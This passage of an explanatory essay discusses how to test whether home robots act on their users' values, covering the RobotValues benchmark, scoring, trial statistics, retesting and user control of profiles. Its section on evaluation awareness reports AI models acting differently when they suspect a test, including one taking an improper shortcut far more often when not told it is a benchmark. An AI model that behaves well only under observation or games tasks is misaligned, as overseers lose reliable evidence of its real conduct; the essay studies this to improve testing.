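3. A language model proposed 17 actions, one for each value in the HRI Value Compass and the list of household norms (privacy is in both). It wrote how each affected person might react to each action, and then used those reactions to name the value the action put first.
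4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.
5. A language model and then one of the researchers removed faulty images.

The value labels can be very specific, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Five language models shared the writing so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. A sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked the results during the process.

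| Step | Scenes before | Scenes after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scene | 16,000 | 15,960 |
| Checking that the scene is realistic and consistent | 15,960 | 12,880 |
| Checking that the actions are feasible and safe | 12,880 | 12,436 |
| Checking that the value labels fit | 12,436 | 12,354 |
| Generating the image | 12,354 | 12,158 |
| Checking the image against the scene | 12,158 | 10,073 |
| Looking at every remaining image by eye | 10,073 | 8,707 |

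The remaining scenes have 59,612 actions in total, about seven each. The last step took one researcher roughly 30 hours, about 11 seconds per image.

Han and colleagues compared the automatic checks with their own judgement on about 100 samples of each kind. Agreement on individual criteria was good, with average F1 scores from 0.88 for scenes to 0.98 for value labels. But a scene had to meet every criterion to be kept, and the F1 score for that overall decision was only 0.68 for scenes and 0.79 for images. So the filter must have kept some scenes the researchers would have rejected, rejected some they would have kept, or both.

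The instructions for writing scenes called for situations where reasonable observers could disagree about the right action, but none of the checks measured whether people do disagree. Nobody asked a sample of residents what they would want the robot to do. A model that rarely picks the privacy option may therefore be neglecting privacy, or it may be choosing what most residents would choose in those scenes.

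### Turning choices into value scores

In the first test, a model receives the image, a short description of the situation and the list of actions, and must pick the most appropriate action. Han and colleagues ran each scene five times with the actions in a different order each time, because an option's position in the list can affect whether a language model picks it.

They then counted each choice as a set of contests. If a robot picks a safety action over a privacy action and an efficiency action, safety beats privacy and safety beats efficiency. The choice gives no information about privacy against efficiency. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each value $i$ a positive worth $w_i$, so that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

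$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

This is the noisily rational formula for two options, with $\beta = 1$ and the logarithm of $w_i$ as the reward. The tester infers the robot's preferences in much the same way as a robot infers its user's.

If there were only two values, and safety beat privacy in 80 of 100 contests, safety would have four times the worth of privacy. The researchers report the logarithms of these worths, shifted to average zero, which here would be about 0.69 for safety and −0.69 for privacy.

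The score is an average over scenes, so a robot that protected privacy in all 20 bathroom scenes and in none of the 80 others would score the same as one that protected it in a random fifth of every kind of scene. Most people would find the second robot much harder to live with.

The ten models tested scored consistently high on safety and on accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. They also tended to score well on consideration for feelings, but they scored low on privacy and the security of sensitive information.

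### Telling a robot to put another value first

An unsuitable default would matter less if users could change it by asking. In the second test, Han and colleagues told each model which value to prioritise and checked whether it picked an action labelled with that value. They separated cases where the requested value matched the model's default choice from those where it conflicted.

| Model | Correct when the request matched the default | Correct when it conflicted |
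|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| Choosing at random | about 35% | about 20% |

When the request conflicted with the default, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average, no better than picking at random.

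The models weren't simply ignoring the request, though, since a model that always repeated its default would have scored 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. In the matched cases, the default action already served the requested value, but these models switched to another action between a fifth and a third of the time, because they misunderstood the request or because their choices vary from one run to the next.

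Misunderstanding explains part of the problem. Han and colleagues also asked the models which value each action put first. In conflicting cases where a model answered correctly, it was more likely to follow the request, but still did so only 16% to 29% of the time. So a model can correctly identify the action that protects privacy and still choose a different one when told to protect privacy.

More specific requests helped a little. Replacing the ten general norms with the detailed labels raised average accuracy in conflicting cases from about 19% to 25%. If the same holds in real homes, "don't come in while I'm dressing" should work better than "respect my privacy", but neither would work reliably.

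Training helped much more. Fine-tuning on 70% of the benchmark raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen, so small models can learn to follow such requests. But the unseen scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, and on a separate set of text questions accuracy rose only from 48% to 54%. A model that follows requests well will also follow them from anyone, so a manufacturer could use the same ability to put its own priorities first.

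Han and colleagues tested only small open models. Those whose names give a size have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They chose models that robotics researchers use and left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They also left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, because running it on the full set would have cost too much and taken too long. Robots that run on the strongest models of late 2026 may follow requests much better, but these results don't show whether they do.

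### What pictures and lists of options leave out

The models in RobotValues choose an action but never carry it out. A robot might correctly choose to leave a woman alone with her box of keepsakes, then knock the box over on its way out. It might also choose to turn its camera away, then keep recording sound. A record of the robot's choices would include neither the first failure, which is one of skill, nor the second, which may be one of values.

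A real robot also has to notice that there is a choice to make and think of the options itself. A robot that might well pick "ask whether she would like company" from a list of seven actions may never consider it while busy mopping.

A larger gap for personal robots is that the scenes exclude most of what such a robot is supposed to learn. Each dilemma had to make sense from a single picture, so the language model was instructed not to base it only on invisible preferences, private memories or prior agreements. This makes the test questions clear, but a picture of the man from the University of New Hampshire pilot at his front door, for example, would not have shown why he resented the reminder about his shoes.

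Finally, Han and colleagues balanced the scenes across 64 countries, ten rooms and five times of day. This gives broad coverage, but it also sets a tenth of the scenes in the storage area, where households spend much less of their time. An error rate on the benchmark is therefore not an estimate of how often a robot would err in a particular home.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

To estimate that rate, a tester has to sample situations from the home in question, or from a good simulation of it. As the previous section showed, 59 right answers in a row put the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The same reasoning covers smaller rates. A robot that fails 1% of the time gets through 300 independent trials without a failure with probability

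$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

After 300 such clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ clean trials put this limit at about $3/n$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | How often a robot at that rate would fail, at 20 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Once a day |
| 1% | 299 | Every 5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Every 50 days |
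| 0.01% | 29,956 | Every 500 days |

Large faults take few trials to find. A robot that chose wrongly 80% of the time would have a 0.8% chance of answering three independent questions correctly. Testers need hundreds of trials to find faults that a family might not notice for a week. A test that allows for mistakes needs more trials. Ruling out a 1% failure rate after seeing one failure takes 473 trials in total.

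The calculation depends on several conditions that are easy to break.

The trials have to be independent. If the tester runs each of 60 situations five times, and the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation, the 300 runs count as only 60 trials and the limit is 4.9%. Han and colleagues kept the five answers to each scene together for a similar reason when they estimated the uncertainty in some of their results.

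The limit also holds only for the mixture of situations in the sample. Suppose one decision in 1,000 comes when a man recovering from a hip fracture tries to get out of bed at night. A random sample of 300 decisions has a 74% chance of including no such moment, so a robot that always failed him could easily pass. The tester has to sample dangerous situations separately. If the robot completes 459 trials in each of five kinds of situation without a failure, or 2,295 in total, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1% in all five.

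The person checking the trials may also miss some failures. If they notice only four out of every five failures, 300 apparently clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

Repeating the test also weakens the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer builds 20 versions of a robot, each with a 1% failure rate, and tests each version in 300 trials. There is a 63% chance that at least one version passes. If the manufacturer sells that version and reports only its result, the family will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A useful report must therefore include the failed attempts.

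The result also applies only to the version tested. A robot that keeps learning during 300 trials spread over two months may be quite different by the end. The tester can avoid this by copying the robot's software and user model and running all the trials on the copy.

### When the model suspects a test

All this assumes that the robot would make the same choices if nobody were testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a language model released in November 2026, found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges this affects its confidence in the model's safety. When a model suspects it is being tested, its good conduct may depend on that suspicion, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

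In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line calling the task a benchmark of agent behaviour. The results are tentative and concern a single computer task. To find out whether a home robot also behaves differently when told it is being tested, a tester could mix unannounced test situations into normal days, with the user's consent, and compare the results with those from an announced test.

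### What should trigger another test

A robot that passed its tests in March may be running different software by June, or serving a user whose needs have changed. The table lists suggested retests.

| What changed | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The maker updated the software | The new model may apply the same profile differently | Everything, including tasks that seem unrelated to the update |
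| The robot has a new user model, or a new user | It acts on different inferences | Situations where this user wants something unusual |
| The user's health changed | The answer key is out of date, even if the robot is the same | The user's wishes first, then the tasks that the change affects |
| Someone moved in, or the household moved | There are new people, rooms and routes | Privacy between residents, and movement around the home |
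| The profile changed gradually | Many small revisions may add up to a large one | A fixed set of situations, against the last approved version |

A change in the user's health is the easiest of these to miss, because nothing about the robot has changed. For example, a man who wanted to do up his own buttons may want help after a stroke, and may want to do it himself again three months later. If the key is out of date after each change, a robot that follows it perfectly will do the wrong thing both times.

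Having people judge every trial again after each update would be slow. Instead, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same 300 situations and have a person review only those where they choose differently, perhaps 12 of them. This method finds new faults but misses those that both versions share, so it can't replace the first full test.

When a robot learns gradually, testers should compare it with the last version that a person approved, not with the previous day's version. If each of 20 updates changes 1% of the robot's choices, each update looks minor, but together they may change up to 20%.

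The robot can help by monitoring its own user model. Andriella and colleagues describe systems that track their confidence in the model and detect when recent behaviour contradicts an inference, so that they can ask the user or revise the inference. They also warn that these checks fail in a predictable way. For example, the robot that kept offering a man word puzzles would predict his choices accurately and grow more confident. Some tests should therefore happen on a fixed date, whether or not the robot has reported a problem.

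Andriella and colleagues also recommend that a robot keep exploring, for instance by occasionally trying something new or asking whether an old inference still holds. This makes outdated inferences easier to find. For people who find unpredictability distressing, such as some autistic children, they suggest introducing changes gradually and openly, with a carer or clinician involved where appropriate.

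Another way to reduce the work is to personalise less. The first of Andriella and colleagues' five recommendations is to ask how far personalisation is necessary or helpful. In their example, a robot that gives cognitive exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment adapts only the difficulty, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement. If each of these had three settings, a tester could examine all 27 combinations, which would be impossible for a robot that adapts to a free-form written profile.

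### Which questions to hold back

In RobotValues, fine-tuning on the benchmark raised a model's score by 60 points but barely improved it elsewhere. A developer could do the same with published test questions, so a tester who doesn't build the robot should keep some questions private.

The most useful test cases to hold back are those that training on typical households wouldn't help with. These include requests that go against the model's default, situations where pleasing the user and helping them require different actions, and the user's unusual wishes, such as wanting a cup right beside the laptop. Testers should also hold back rare dangers, because a developer who knows which ones are in the test may fix only those.

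Once a developer has seen the robot fail a held-back question and has repaired the failure, the robot's next answer to that question shows whether the repair worked, but it doesn't count as one of 300 independent trials. The tester has to replace the question with a new one from the same kind of situation.

The tester also has to keep an adaptive robot from learning from the test. If the trials run on the family's own robot, it may treat them as ordinary interactions. After 300 staged requests to protect privacy, it might infer that the user is unusually private. Running the trials on a copy of the robot prevents this. For tests in the home, the tester can restore the earlier user model afterwards.

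### Who reviews the record

Routine performance figures are a poor guide to whether a robot is serving its user. A robot that does up a man's buttons every morning will score well on speed and compliance. Andriella and colleagues point out that helping too much may count as success on these measures, and they recommend also measuring the person's autonomy, confidence and skills over time. A reviewer would need to check whether the man can still do up his own buttons, because a log of the robot's successes would not show this.

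In the cognitive exercise example, therapists can review and adjust the robot's decisions, and they periodically check the user model for systematic errors and outdated assumptions. Developers, clinicians and caregivers agree on who is responsible for what, and the system keeps logs for auditing. Dividing responsibility seems sensible, because a therapist can judge whether an exercise is too easy but probably can't tell whether a software update caused the robot to choose it.

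Reviewers also have to check the components that the robot's decisions depend on. Andriella and colleagues ask how to audit the ones that recognise faces, expressions and speech, whose errors may affect some groups more than others. If a robot often mishears a woman because of her accent, its profile of her may record that she doesn't answer reminders. An audit that looked only at how the robot uses the profile would miss this error.

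Clinicians won't always be the right reviewers. Marie, for example, may not want her nurse to see how often she really walked to the kitchen. Households also include people who never agreed to the robot's presence, and Andriella and colleagues leave open who should control recordings of visitors. It would be reasonable to start by showing reviewers the robot's decisions and the inferences behind them, and to require a further reason before showing them images or conversations.

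It is also unclear who is responsible for a failure that the review misses. The robot's maker, the organisation that provides it, the engineers and a relative who changed a setting may all have contributed. One robot may also contain AI systems from several companies. Andriella and colleagues call for clearer law on responsibility and for records detailed enough to identify the cause of harm.

### Contesting or resetting the profile

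Users can't contest an inference they don't know about. Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots explain what they infer about a person as well as what they record. Suppose a robot infers that a woman is forgetful because she ignored its reminders, when she actually ignored them because they were annoying. A screen that lists "camera, microphone, movement data" wouldn't show her that inference. She would need to see it, find out roughly what it was based on, and be able to explain why she ignored the reminders.

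They also want users to be able to pause the robot, change or override its actions, and delete their data, with cues that show when it is recording. Controls should offer different levels, because someone may accept detailed sensing in the kitchen but very little in the bedroom. The robot should get a person's approval before some unprompted actions, such as giving unnecessary reminders or encouraging the user to do what is "best" for them.

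Hard conflicts need rules made in advance. One of their examples is a person with diabetes who wants to eat a lot of ice lollies. They recommend working out the robot's response beforehand with users, medical experts and ethicists. That would also give the tester an answer to check the robot's behaviour against.

A full reset removes the wrong inference about forgetfulness, but also everything the robot has correctly learned, so deleting one inference at a time is usually better. A full reset makes more sense when the robot passes to another user, since the old profile doesn't fit the new user. Withdrawing the robot altogether can also do harm, and Andriella and colleagues argue that a person who has come to depend on it should get help to regain their independence.

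European law backs some of these controls. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to social robots that process personal data, and Andriella and colleagues list its requirements on consent, transparency, collecting no more data than necessary and using it only for stated purposes. Articles 15 to 17 give people the right to obtain their data, correct errors and, in many cases, demand erasure. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which seems to cover an inference such as "finds bending difficult". Andriella and colleagues note that the boundary between personal and other data is often unclear for robots in practice, and that robotics companies have few common standards for protecting privacy. They also point to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and to the privacy framework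 of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which supports access to one's own data.

Deleting a robot's records can prevent people from reviewing its decisions. If a user erases three months of records, nobody can later work out why the robot stopped reminding them to take their medication. A household could agree to keep a short record of important decisions and delete images and conversations sooner, but the user would have to know about this before the robot started recording.

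Correcting a profile also doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave differently. A vision-language model can read "she is not forgetful" and still repeat every reminder, much as the models in RobotValues recognised which action protected privacy but chose a different one. If the maker has fine-tuned the model on the household's data, deleting the profile may leave some of what the model learned. To check a full reset, the tester can run the same situations on the reset robot and on a new one with the same software. If their choices differ consistently, the reset hasn't removed everything.
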